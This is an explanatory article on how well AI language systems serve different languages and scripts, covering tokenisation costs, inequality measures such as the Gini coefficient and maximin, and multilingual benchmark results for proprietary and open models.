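# Fairness of AI systems across languages and scripts

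## Languages, scripts and the text that AI systems learn from

AI systems such as chatbots, translation programs and speech recognisers are fair across languages and scripts if they serve people equally well whatever language they use and whatever characters they write it in. Current systems do not meet this standard. According to *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), most major language models perform worse outside English, especially in languages with little digital text.

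Suppose two people ask the same chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, one in English and the other in Punjabi. The Punjabi speaker may get a less accurate answer, pay more for it, or have weaker protection against dangerous advice. Punjabi is regularly written in two scripts, and the quality of the answer may also depend on which one the person uses. Measurement can show how large these differences are, but not whether they are unfair. An unavoidable gap that does users little harm is morally different from one that a company could close at little expense and that leaves a parent with the wrong dose.

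### Language, script and spelling

A language can exist without being written down. A script is a set of written characters. Many languages can share a script, and some languages are written in more than one. Unicode, the standard that gives a numeric code to each character in digital text, organizes characters by script rather than by language, so English, Vietnamese and Swahili use the same Latin characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts*, a single script may be used for tens or hundreds of languages, while Hangul is typically used only for Korean.

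Conversely, some languages are multi-script, meaning that people regularly write them in more than one script. Punjabi speakers in India mostly use Gurmukhi, and those in Pakistan mostly use Shahmukhi, a form of the Arabic script. Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin. Japanese is a little different because its writers combine Han characters, hiragana and katakana within one sentence, so there are usually no separate versions of a text in different scripts to compare.

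Spelling conventions vary within a script. "Colour" and "color" are the same English word in the same Latin letters, and writers of Arabic and Hebrew may add or omit marks for vowels. Chinese is a borderline case between a difference of spelling and a difference of script. Unicode treats Simplified and Traditional characters as parts of one Han script, whereas *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) classes the choice between them as an alternation of scripts. Under either classification, a reader in Taipei may get worse service than a reader in Beijing.

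Romanised text is written in Latin letters, in a language that customarily uses another script. It is common in South Asia, where many people type Hindi or Punjabi on a Latin keyboard. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so the word for "no" may appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nahee". A system that handles Hindi well in Devanagari, its customary script, may therefore make errors on the romanised Hindi that people use in phone messages.

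Version 17 of Unicode, released in 2025, covers 172 scripts. Version 18 added Seal, Jurchen and Proto-Cuneiform in September 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Unicode 18.0 Released with 13,007 New Characters* (2026). The online catalogue World's Writing Systems marks all three additions as historical, and of the 175 scripts now in the standard, 73 are ancient or historic. The total therefore overstates how many communities need AI systems to support their script.

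Unicode also leaves some communities out. The catalogue lists scripts still in use that Unicode does not yet include, among them Kpelle and Loma in West Africa and Afáka in South America. Someone can photograph a page of Kpelle script but cannot send it as standard digital text, and a language model cannot read it in that form. Inclusion can take decades. Adlam, a script for the Fula language of West Africa, dates from the 1980s and entered Unicode in 2016.

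### High-resource and low-resource

A language is high-resource if there is a large amount of digital text in it for AI systems to learn from, and low-resource if there is little. Unlabelled text is ordinary writing, such as news articles and forum posts. Labelled text includes information people have added for training or testing, such as a correct translation or a note that a review is favourable. According to Stanford HAI, low-resource languages such as Swahili and Burmese lack both kinds, and the text that exists is often of poor quality or unrepresentative of how people use the language.

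A low-resource language can have many speakers, as Swahili does with tens of millions. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, a blog post from August 2026, compares numbers of speakers with numbers of web addresses. It finds that English accounts for nearly half of all addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries are under-represented even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. A separate count of websites, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), similarly puts English at 49.5 percent in mid-August 2026, with Spanish at 6.0 percent and German at 5.9 percent. The English share had barely changed in a year.

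The Internet Society's *What are the most used languages on the Internet?* reports that only around 16 percent of the world's people speak English. About 5 percent of people are native speakers. The English share of websites is therefore roughly three times the share of people who speak the language and ten times the share who grew up with it.

These web figures are only a rough guide to the text a model learns from. A count of sites gives a one-page shop the same weight as an encyclopaedia, and W3Techs' percentages cover only sites whose language it knows. Developers also filter what they collect and add books and other material. But the imbalance is too large for such corrections to remove. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) write that around 1,500 of the more than 7,000 living languages have easily available data.

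To explain why the amount of text in a language does not match its number of speakers, Peppin and colleagues point to the history of who had computers, money and institutional support. Their own example is Aya, a volunteer project that set out to gather training data in many languages. Its Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers, but contributions stopped suddenly when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

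To make finer distinctions than high and low, many studies use a scheme that Pratik Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. It sorts languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much unlabelled text and how much labelled data exist for each. Languages in class 0 have almost none of either, while those in class 5, such as English, Spanish and Japanese, have plenty of both. Class 4 languages have about as much unlabelled text as class 5 languages but less labelled data, and class 1 languages have some unlabelled text but almost no labelled data. The scheme does not take the number of speakers into account. Later studies often adapt it, either by leaving out class 0, for which they may have nothing to test, or by merging the six classes into high, medium and low.

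Researchers can grade scripts in the same way, but a language and its script may get different grades. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 158 scripts by their presence on the web. Only Latin counts as high-resource. Nine scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic, Devanagari and Han, are mid-resource, and the other 148 are low-resource. The low-resource group includes dead scripts, but also Ethiopic, Khmer and Sinhala, which tens of millions of people use. Swahili, for example, is a low-resource language written in a high-resource script. Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopic script, is a low-resource language in a low-resource script.

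A resource level describes a language or a script, but people who use the same language can be affected differently. When a chatbot's Swahili fails, a nurse in Nairobi who reads both Swahili and English can switch to English, but a patient who reads only Swahili cannot. The same gap between the two languages therefore affects the patient more. Many people are in the nurse's position to some degree, because they are fluent in one language, can read a second and can type in two scripts. This makes scores for languages only indirect evidence of what a particular person loses.

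### From characters to tokens

Most of the systems discussed here are, or contain, large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Text goes through two conversions before the model processes it, so the model does not receive letters as a reader sees them. Both conversions handle some scripts differently from others.

The first turns characters into bytes, the small units in which computers store data. The usual method is an encoding named UTF-8. As Shani and colleagues set out, an English letter takes one byte in UTF-8, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. In many scripts of South Asia, what a reader perceives as one written unit may consist of a consonant and one or more attached signs, and each of these takes three bytes. The word for "water" makes the differences visible:

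| Word | Language and script | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | English, Latin | 5 | 5 |
| ਪਾਣੀ | Punjabi, Gurmukhi | 4 | 12 |
| پانی | Punjabi, Shahmukhi | 4 | 8 |
| pani | Punjabi, romanised | 4 | 4 |
| вода | Serbian, Cyrillic | 4 | 8 |
| voda | Serbian, Latin | 4 | 4 |
| 水 | Chinese, Han | 1 | 3 |

The same Punjabi word takes three times as many bytes in Gurmukhi as in Latin letters. Chinese and Gurmukhi have the most bytes per character of any row, but Chinese takes the fewest bytes in total because the whole word is one character. Bytes per character alone are therefore a poor guide to how much space a message will need.

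The second conversion groups bytes into tokens, the units the model processes. Developers usually fix the list of possible tokens in advance, using a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes and a large sample of text. A program finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in the sample, joins them into a new unit, and repeats the search. In English text, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". The program stops when the list reaches a size the developers have chosen.

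The tokens depend on how often sequences appear in the sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while a Punjabi word may remain in several pieces. Some pieces may even begin or end in the middle of a character, since the procedure works on bytes rather than characters. Giving every character its own token would prevent this, but Unicode 18 has 172,808 characters, so the list of tokens would be very long before it included any whole words. The usual measure of the inequality between languages is the token premium, the number of tokens a text needs in one language divided by the number its English equivalent needs. The premium matters to users because providers commonly charge by the token.

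### How a model learns from text

At the start of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely. By repeating this over an enormous body of text, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of style without being given a dictionary or a list of rules.

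ਪਾਣੀ and پانی are the same word, but they have no character in common, so a model can connect them only through the contexts in which each appears. Shani and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that when one meaning has several written forms, the evidence for it is spread across them. A language written in several scripts may therefore offer a model less text per script than its total suggests. Patterns that a model learns in one language can improve its performance in another, but models still tend to be weaker where text is scarce.

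Developers then train the model on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. This text is even less balanced across languages than the web. Peppin and colleagues describe the datasets as almost entirely focused on English.

It is hard to tell which languages a finished model supports. Web text collected as English contains passages in other languages, so a model may reply in a language that nobody deliberately trained it on or tested it in. Peppin and colleagues note that developers do not routinely list the languages their models support, and that people use some models in many more languages than the developer claims. A fluent reply in Khmer therefore does not show that anyone has checked the quality of the model's Khmer.

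### Benchmarks

Researchers check quality with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. They can then give the same test to different systems, or to one system in different languages. The tasks may be multiple-choice questions, passages to translate or recordings to transcribe.

*GlotOCR Bench* tests optical character recognition, the conversion of pictures of text into digital text. Kargaran and colleagues collected real sentences, up to 100 for most scripts, and turned each into two images, one clean and one made to look like an aged document. They chose fonts that could display every character and inspected ten images per script by eye. Each system then transcribed the images. On the main measure, a transcription passes if its wrong, missing and extra characters total no more than 5 percent of the length of the original.

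The sentences in that benchmark differ from script to script, so part of any difference in scores could come from harder sentences. A parallel test avoids this problem by using items with the same meaning in every language or script. However, someone must translate the items, and a clumsy translation can make a question harder in Punjabi than it was in English.

Scarce text hampers testing as well as training, so test scores are often least trustworthy in the languages where systems most need checking. Kargaran and colleagues could not find even 100 sentences or words for 68 of their 158 scripts. Researchers often use another language model to grade open-ended answers, which have no single correct form. Peppin and colleagues warn that such models are likely to be less reliable judges in low-resource languages.

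## Measures of inequality between languages

A benchmark run in twenty languages produces twenty scores. Researchers summarize how unequal these scores are with one or two numbers, and the choice of measure can determine which of two systems looks fairer. In the examples below, a score is the share of questions a system answers correctly.

### Comparing one language with English

The simplest measures compare a single language with English. If e is the score in English and s the score in the other language, both between 0 and 1, then:

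- absolute gap to English = e − s
- score as a percentage of English = 100 × s ÷ e
- ratio of errors = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − e)

Suppose a model scores 90 percent in English and 88 percent in Punjabi. The absolute gap is 2 points, and the Punjabi score is about 2 percent lower than the English one. But English speakers get 10 wrong answers in every hundred and Punjabi speakers get 12, which is 20 percent more. The relative difference in scores looks small because it divides the 2-point gap by the 90 percent of questions that the model gets right in English. A parent asking about a dose of medicine has more reason to care about the wrong answers.

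The ratio of scores and the ratio of errors move further apart as scores rise. If a model scores 98 percent in English and 96 percent in Punjabi, its Punjabi score is 98 percent of its English score, but it makes twice as many errors in Punjabi. Near the bottom of the scale, the ratio of scores shows the larger difference. If a model scores 10 percent in English and 5 percent in Punjabi, the score halves, while errors rise only from 90 to 95 in a hundred. The ratio of errors can also exaggerate small differences. A model that scores 99.9 percent in English and 99.7 percent in Punjabi makes three times as many errors in Punjabi, but that is only one extra mistake in 500 questions. The absolute gap most directly reflects what users experience, but it does not show whether two extra errors are added to ten or to fifty.

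Multiple-choice tests also overstate how much of its English performance a model keeps in weaker languages, because guessing earns points. With four options, it earns about 25 percent. A model that scores 85 in English and 40 in Punjabi appears to keep 47 percent of its English performance. Subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn leaves 60 in English and 15 in Punjabi, so the model keeps a quarter.

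All three measures treat English as the standard, so a gap can close because the English score fell.

### Summarising many languages

Other measures summarise all the languages at once. Let there be n languages with scores x₁ to xₙ and a mean score m. The crudest summary is the lowest score. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their mean, divided by that mean:

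CV = √(Σᵢ(xᵢ − m)² ÷ n) ÷ m

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, starts from the differences between pairs of scores. It adds up the difference for every pair, counting each pair in both orders, and divides by 2n² times the mean:

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²m)

Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, combines the level of the scores with their inequality:

W = m × (1 − G)

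Sen welfare is the average result of drawing two languages at random, allowing the same one twice, and taking the lower of their two scores.

Three imaginary systems, each tested in the same four languages, show how these measures can disagree.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.50 in all four | 0.38 in all four |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
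| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Sen welfare | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

For A, the differences between the six pairs of languages add up to 1.6, or 3.2 when each pair is counted in both orders. Dividing 3.2 by 2 × 16 × 0.70 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.14.

B and C tie for first place on the Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation, and A comes last. Yet C is worse than A in every language, so switching from A to C would benefit nobody. Any measure of spread alone can favor a worse system in this way. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance across languages in a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error), so a system that is equally bad in every language counts as fair.

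Maximin, the rule of preferring the system whose worst-served group does best, selects B. Choosing B over A raises the fourth language's score by 10 points and lowers the first's by 40. The mean selects A, and so does Sen welfare, even after penalizing A for its inequality. An equal system would need to score more than 0.60 in every language to beat A on Sen welfare. The formula sets this trade-off between average and equality, and someone who cares more about equality could reasonably want a larger penalty for inequality.

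The same problem occurs with real models. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.11 on tests of understanding for both Sarvam-30B and Aya-Expanse-32B, two openly available models, although their mean scores were 0.35 and 0.56.

### Choosing a model by its lowest score

Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) argue for maximin in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* When one multilingual model is better in some languages and a second is better in others, researchers usually choose the one with the higher unweighted average but, according to Choudhury and Deshpande, rarely give a reason. The average also fits badly with a main purpose of multilingual models, which is to serve languages that have too little data for a good model of their own. Insisting on equal scores would be no better, since it could mean choosing a model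 that is weaker overall. Choudhury and Deshpande therefore recommend maximin, a rule from the political philosopher John Rawls, which here means choosing the model whose lowest score is highest. If two models tie on the lowest score, the second-lowest decides.

They applied the rule to published results for four models on nine test sets. XLM-R had the best average on all nine, but MMTE had the highest minimum score on three. The difference was clearest on a test of labelling words by part of speech, where XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, but their scores in their worst languages were 15.9 and 43.1. Raising the lowest score by 27 points seems worth a 0.3-point drop in the average.

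Maximin works less well on another of the three tasks, finding names of people and places. It selects MMTE, whose lowest score was 3.9, over XLM-R, whose lowest was 1.3. But both scores are too low to be useful, and MMTE's average score is 7 points lower. Maximin ignores how much the lowest score improves and how much performance is lost elsewhere.

Choudhury and Deshpande support the rule with a theorem from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many interests into one decision. The theorem derives maximin from several conditions. One is that a model is better than another if it does at least as well in every language. Another, the least difference principle, covers two models whose scores differ in only two languages. If one model has a higher score in the weaker language and a lower score in the stronger, without reversing the order of the two languages, that model is preferable.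 The principle applies whatever the size of the changes, so it ranks scores of 0.41 and 0.42 above scores of 0.40 and 0.90. Anyone who finds that ranking unacceptable has a reason to reject the principle, and therefore the derivation that depends on it.

A second argument for maximin applies even if a developer does not care about equality. Suppose the developer wants the highest average score across its users but does not know which languages they will use. If they all used the worst-served language, the average would equal the lowest score. Maximin makes that lowest score as high as possible, so it gives the best guaranteed average. The argument is strongest for a model released worldwide and weaker for a company that already knows who its customers are.

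Maximin also poses a measurement problem, because the whole decision depends on one score, often from a language with a small or poorly translated test. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine outliers first and decide whether the test is reliable enough to include them. This is sensible, but dropping the lowest-scoring language may exclude the people the rule is meant to protect. Test scores also cannot settle whether justice calls for maximin, equality or only a sufficient level of service.

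### The Gini coefficient and untested languages

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the Gini coefficient as a measure of equality between languages. (NLP, or natural language processing, is computing that deals with human language.) They rejected the standard deviation and the range because both depend on the scale of the scores and are sensitive to outliers. The Gini coefficient has several properties they wanted. It falls when a strong language loses a little and a weak one gains as much, and when every language gains the same amount. If A improved by 0.10 in all four languages, its coefficient would drop from 0.14 to 0.125, although every absolute gap would stay the same.

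A more troublesome property of the Gini coefficient is that multiplying every score by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so a system with half of A's score in each language would also get 0.14. The coefficient also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. A's error rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, which give a coefficient of 0.33. A company that reports the inequality of its scores will therefore look better than one that reports the inequality of its errors, even if their systems are identical.

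Khanuja and colleagues tested models on four tasks for English and the 22 languages that India's constitution recognises. Even the best models had an average Gini coefficient of about 0.76. They compare this with income coefficients of 0.34 to 0.53 for rich countries around 2008. Taken at face value, these figures imply far more inequality between these languages than between incomes in any of those countries.

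Most of that figure comes from missing tests. Khanuja and colleagues included all 23 languages in the calculation and scored those without test data as zero. If k of n languages have the same score and the rest have zero, the Gini coefficient is 1 − k ÷ n. One of the four tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, had test data in only three of the 23 languages. Equal scores in those three would give a coefficient of 0.87, and the reported values were 0.87 to 0.88. When Khanuja and colleagues left out the untested languages, the average over the four tasks fell to between 0.035 and 0.10, depending on the model and its training.

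Both calculations are defensible. The lack of a test is a kind of neglect, and leaving out untested languages makes the field look more equal than it is. But neither 0.76 nor the lower figures measure how well models work in Bodo or Santali, for which these tasks had no tests.

Researchers have since applied the formula to resource use as well as scores. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026), for example, applies it to the number of tokens used to represent the same text in different languages.

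The Gini coefficient does not show which languages do worse. If a system's best and worst languages exchanged scores, the coefficient would not change. A related measure, the generalised entropy index, partly addresses this because it splits exactly into inequality between groups of languages and inequality within them. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026), a study of hidden marks that identify AI-written text, uses a version equal to half the squared coefficient of variation. The study groups languages by family and, as a check, by script.

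Splitting inequality into parts within and between language families can produce figures that are easy to misread. Six of the study's families contained only one language, so they could have no inequality within them. Even random groupings of the same sizes put about 70 percent of the inequality between groups. A claim that most inequality lies between scripts would need the same comparison with random groupings. The study also publishes each language's score, so readers can calculate all the other measures.

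### Counting speakers or counting languages

The summaries so far give each language equal weight, whether it has a thousand speakers or a hundred million. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, made the weight adjustable. They first divide the score in each language by the best possible score, to get a utility u between 0 and 1. If the language has p speakers, its weight, which they call demand, is:

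d = p^τ ÷ (the sum of p^τ over all languages)

Their global measure M is the sum of d × u over all languages. It is 0 if the technology helps nobody and 1 if it is perfect in every language. The exponent τ controls the weighting, which is proportional to a language's number of speakers at τ = 1 and equal for all languages at τ = 0.

This choice can change which system ranks higher. In the example of systems A and B, suppose that the first three languages have 5 million speakers each and the fourth, where A scores only 0.40, has 85 million. Weighting the languages equally gives A 0.70 and B 0.50. Weighting them by number of speakers gives A 0.05 × (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70) + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.46, which is below B's 0.50. At the halfway point, τ = 0.5, A is ahead again with 0.57.

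Languages with the best technology tend to have many speakers, so weighting by speakers usually gives a more favorable result than counting every language equally. *GlobalBench* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2023) collected test results across many tasks and calculated both measures. For finding names in text, the score was 0.45 by speakers and 0.007 by languages, where 1 would be perfect. The collection had data for this task in 60 of 6,671 languages, but those 60 covered 59 percent of the world's population.

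The weighting also determines where further work appears most valuable. Blasi and colleagues found that weighting languages by their number of speakers favours Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which current technology already serves fairly well. An intermediate weighting favours languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor technology. Weighting every language equally favours those of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri. The right value of τ depends on whether one wants to help as many people as possible or to keep every language usable, so the data cannot determine it.

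Song and colleagues chose τ = 0.4 to rank the most under-served languages. Punjabi ranked high, as expected, but so did Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text. Portuguese ranked high because the benchmarks in the collection did not include it, and the calculation again treated a missing result as a zero.

Counts of speakers have their own weaknesses. A nurse who speaks Swahili and English is counted once for each language, so the totals measure coverage rather than distinct people, as *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) notes of its own figures. Weighting by speakers also assumes that a system half as accurate is half as useful, but a translation that is right half the time may be useless. Blasi and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness may not be proportional to score, and that users of the same language may not benefit equally. In one of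 their comparisons, the utility of question answering was about 10 percent lower for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for speakers in Kenya.

A single figure for a language written in several scripts can hide a gap between them in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by treating Punjabi in Gurmukhi and Punjabi in Shahmukhi as separate items, each weighted by the number of people who write it. Even then, a system that scores 70 percent in both scripts could be right in only one of the two on as many as 60 percent of the questions. A separate measure, the Script Consistency Rate, therefore compares the answers themselves.

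### Comparing results from different tests

Low-resource languages often appear in only a few benchmarks, which makes their average scores unreliable. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) analysed eleven datasets in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Haitian Creole appears in only one of them, and models do well on that dataset. It ranks tenth of 53 languages by average score, but falls to 34th when Hu and colleagues adjust for the dataset's difficulty.

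They make this correction with a statistical model of 1,364 published scores from 13 language models and model variants. It treats each score as a sum of parts:

score = overall level + language effect + task effect + model effect + unexplained remainder

The first three parts give the "performance potential" for a language and task, which is the score one would expect from an average model in the sample. From this Hu and colleagues derive their three measures:

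- Language potential is the expected score of a typical model in that language on a typical task.
- The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by the performance potential for the same language and task. A model that scores 60 where the potential is 50 has a ratio of 1.2.
- The coefficient of variation of that ratio, across all the languages and tasks on which a model has results, measures how uneven the model is.

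Models with a higher average were not always more equal across languages. GPT-4 had a mean ratio of 1.07 and a coefficient of variation of 0.23, while the older mT5-Base had a lower mean, 0.98, but also a lower coefficient, 0.18. Both measures improved across OpenAI's models from text-davinci-003 to GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, with the mean ratio rising from 0.68 to 0.85 to 1.07 and the coefficient falling from 0.46 to 0.25 to 0.23. Translating the questions into English before giving them to GPT-4 lowered its coefficient to 0.10 and raised its mean slightly, to 1.11. These 2023 results are for models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show how unequal current systems are.

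The comparison between GPT-4 and mT5-Base is not quite equal, because researchers had trained mT5-Base further for the tasks, whereas GPT-4 worked from a few examples in its instructions. The coefficient also mixes differences between languages with differences between tasks, so a model that is good at answering questions and bad at labelling words will get a higher value even if it performs equally well in every language. The statistical model assumes that a language is equally hard for every system, which is doubtful for a system built specially for Indian languages. Hu and colleagues mention the lack of interactions between language and system as a limitation, and add that they have not shown that a lower coefficient means fairer service for users.

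A more serious problem is the standard of comparison. Hu and colleagues call a model fair if each language reaches the level that is realistic with present resources, which they estimate from what existing models achieve. They estimate this level at 80 for Dutch and 23 for Wolof, a language of Senegal. A model that scored 70 in Dutch and 20 in Wolof on a typical task would reach about 87% of the estimated level in both, so it would count as almost perfectly equal even though it gave Wolof speakers a wrong answer four times out of five.

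## Accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, answers translated exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English. The gap is much larger for smaller, cheaper models. Exam questions leave out much that matters to users, including how well a model writes and whether it knows anything about where they live.

### The strongest models

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a large set of English multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Global-MMLU extends it to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists Global-MMLU results for four models in English and 14 other languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

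| Language | Customary script | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| German | Latin | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| Japanese | Han, hiragana, katakana | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
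| Swahili | Latin | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 |

Most of the differences in the Fable column are too small to interpret. Anthropic left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7 percent of the questions behind any one score. That is larger than the gap between the Spanish and Yoruba scores. The page gives no absolute scores, but if Fable got 93 percent right in English, it would make about a fifth more mistakes in Yoruba than in English.

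The two weakest languages both use the Latin script. Japanese, which uses three scripts, is within 0.1 points of German for every model. So among these languages, having little digital text seems to matter more than having a non-Latin script.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* showed much larger gaps. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89.8 percent of its English score in Swahili and 80.3 percent in Yoruba. Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached 78.3 and 52.7 percent, and guessing would account for part of those scores. In the later table, Haiku's Yoruba score is 87 percent of its English score, but the two tables are not directly comparable because the test and the reasoning settings changed. The earlier table used a version of MMLU that professional translators had put into 14 languages. A change of test probably cannot explain a rise of that size, so the models have very likely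 improved, but these two tables cannot show by how much.

The newer scores come from models working at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before they answer. People who choose a lower setting to save time or money may see larger differences in performance between languages. The scores also cover only one company's models, so they do not show whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 performs as evenly across languages.

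### Small and open models

The choice of model matters far more to a Yoruba speaker than to a Spanish speaker. If Haiku 5.5 did as well as Fable 5.2 in English, a Spanish speaker who switched from Fable to Haiku would lose about 1.7 percent of the right answers, and a Yoruba speaker about 11.7 percent. Both would lose more if Haiku is weaker in English. A clinic building its own chatbot on a tight budget may well choose Haiku, the smaller model, and could miss the loss in Yoruba if it tested only in Spanish or English.

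The same pattern appears between proprietary models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, introduced AfroBench, a collection of tests in 64 African languages. A shorter version, AfroBench-Lite, has seven tasks in 14 of the languages, including mathematics, reading comprehension and translation. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, give average scores on it for several models:

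| Model | Type | English | 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | proprietary | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | open | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

The four models score within 1.5 points of one another in English but are more than 23 points apart in the African languages. Someone choosing by English scores alone would see little difference between them and might pick Gemma 2 over Gemma 3. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the table is better evidence of this pattern than of the size of the gaps today.

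An average over seven tasks also hides where a model fails. GPT-4.1 scored only 3 points lower in the African languages than in English at recognising what a user wants, such as to book a flight or pay a bill. It scored 11 points lower on knowledge questions and more than 22 points lower in mathematics. A company could reasonably use it to sort customers' messages in Hausa, but not to tutor students in mathematics in that language.

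Azime and colleagues also summarise a comparison of world regions in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B each had lower average scores on all four tasks in African languages than in those of any other region. In reading comprehension, the three models averaged between 61 and 77 percent in African languages and between 87 and 93 percent in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe.

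*AfrIFact* (2026) tested a more recent proprietary model, GPT-5.2, on checking health claims in English and ten African languages. When GPT-5.2 had evidence to consult, it scored 83 to 84 in English and 78 to 79 on average in the African languages. Its lowest scores were in Wolof, at about 74. The open model Gemma 3 12B scored between 58 and 71 in English and between 49 and 52 in the African languages, so GPT-5.2 was more accurate in Wolof than Gemma was in English.

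The gap between open and proprietary models was even wider a little earlier. On *IrokoBench*, a set of tests that people translated into 17 African languages, the best open model reached only 63 percent of GPT-4o's performance.

Size explains only part of these differences. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) further trained several small open models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly text in 20 African languages, with some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, and smaller amounts of computer code, mathematics and machine-translated text. They then tested the models on the AfroBench-Lite tasks. Qwen 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, improved its average score in the African languages from 33.5 to 59.1. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 63.6, higher than the 60.7 scored by the unmodified Gemma 3 27B, which is about twice its size.

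These gains sometimes came with losses in other languages. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 14 points in the African languages, but its English score fell from 68.1 to 60.6. Qwen 3 8B kept its English score, so the loss isn't inevitable.

The gains also went almost entirely to the languages in the training text. Yu and colleagues tested a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5, on five languages they had left out of the original 20: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Its average score in these five was 32.3 before the extra training and 32.0 afterwards. When they added 30 more languages to the training text, including these five, the average rose to 48.6, and scores in the original 20 did not fall. A reported improvement "in African languages" may therefore not extend to those missing from the training text.

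### Sharing a large model between languages

To save money, a provider can send each question to a small model first and pass it to a larger one only if the small model's confidence seems low. Engineers call this routing. It could disadvantage speakers of languages in which models perform worse if the small model often gives wrong answers with high confidence in those languages.

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave language models three multiple-choice tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, which use four different scripts. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families, Qwen, Gemma and Llama. For each question, the small model assigns a probability to every option, and its confidence is the difference between the two highest probabilities. For example, a model that gives its top two options 0.48 and 0.45 has a confidence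 of 0.03. The researchers pooled the questions in all four languages and passed the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one for every family and test, so access to it was worth having. On average, English speakers got the least of it:

| Language | Questions sent to the larger model (%) | Accuracy with pooled routing (%) | Accuracy with equal shares (%) |
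|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Hindi | 50.9 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Bangla | 53.0 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Urdu | 52.1 | 47.9 | 47.6 |

No language was consistently at a disadvantage. English had the smallest share in five of the nine combinations of family and test, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. The largest gap between two languages' shares was 30 percentage points.

Hossen and colleagues conclude that English is the most clearly disadvantaged language. This is true of access to the larger model, but English still had the highest accuracy by more than 9 points. When they gave each language the same share of access (last column), the gap between English and Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points, because English gained accuracy and Urdu lost it. Someone who cares about the quality of the answers people get should therefore prefer the unequal shares here.

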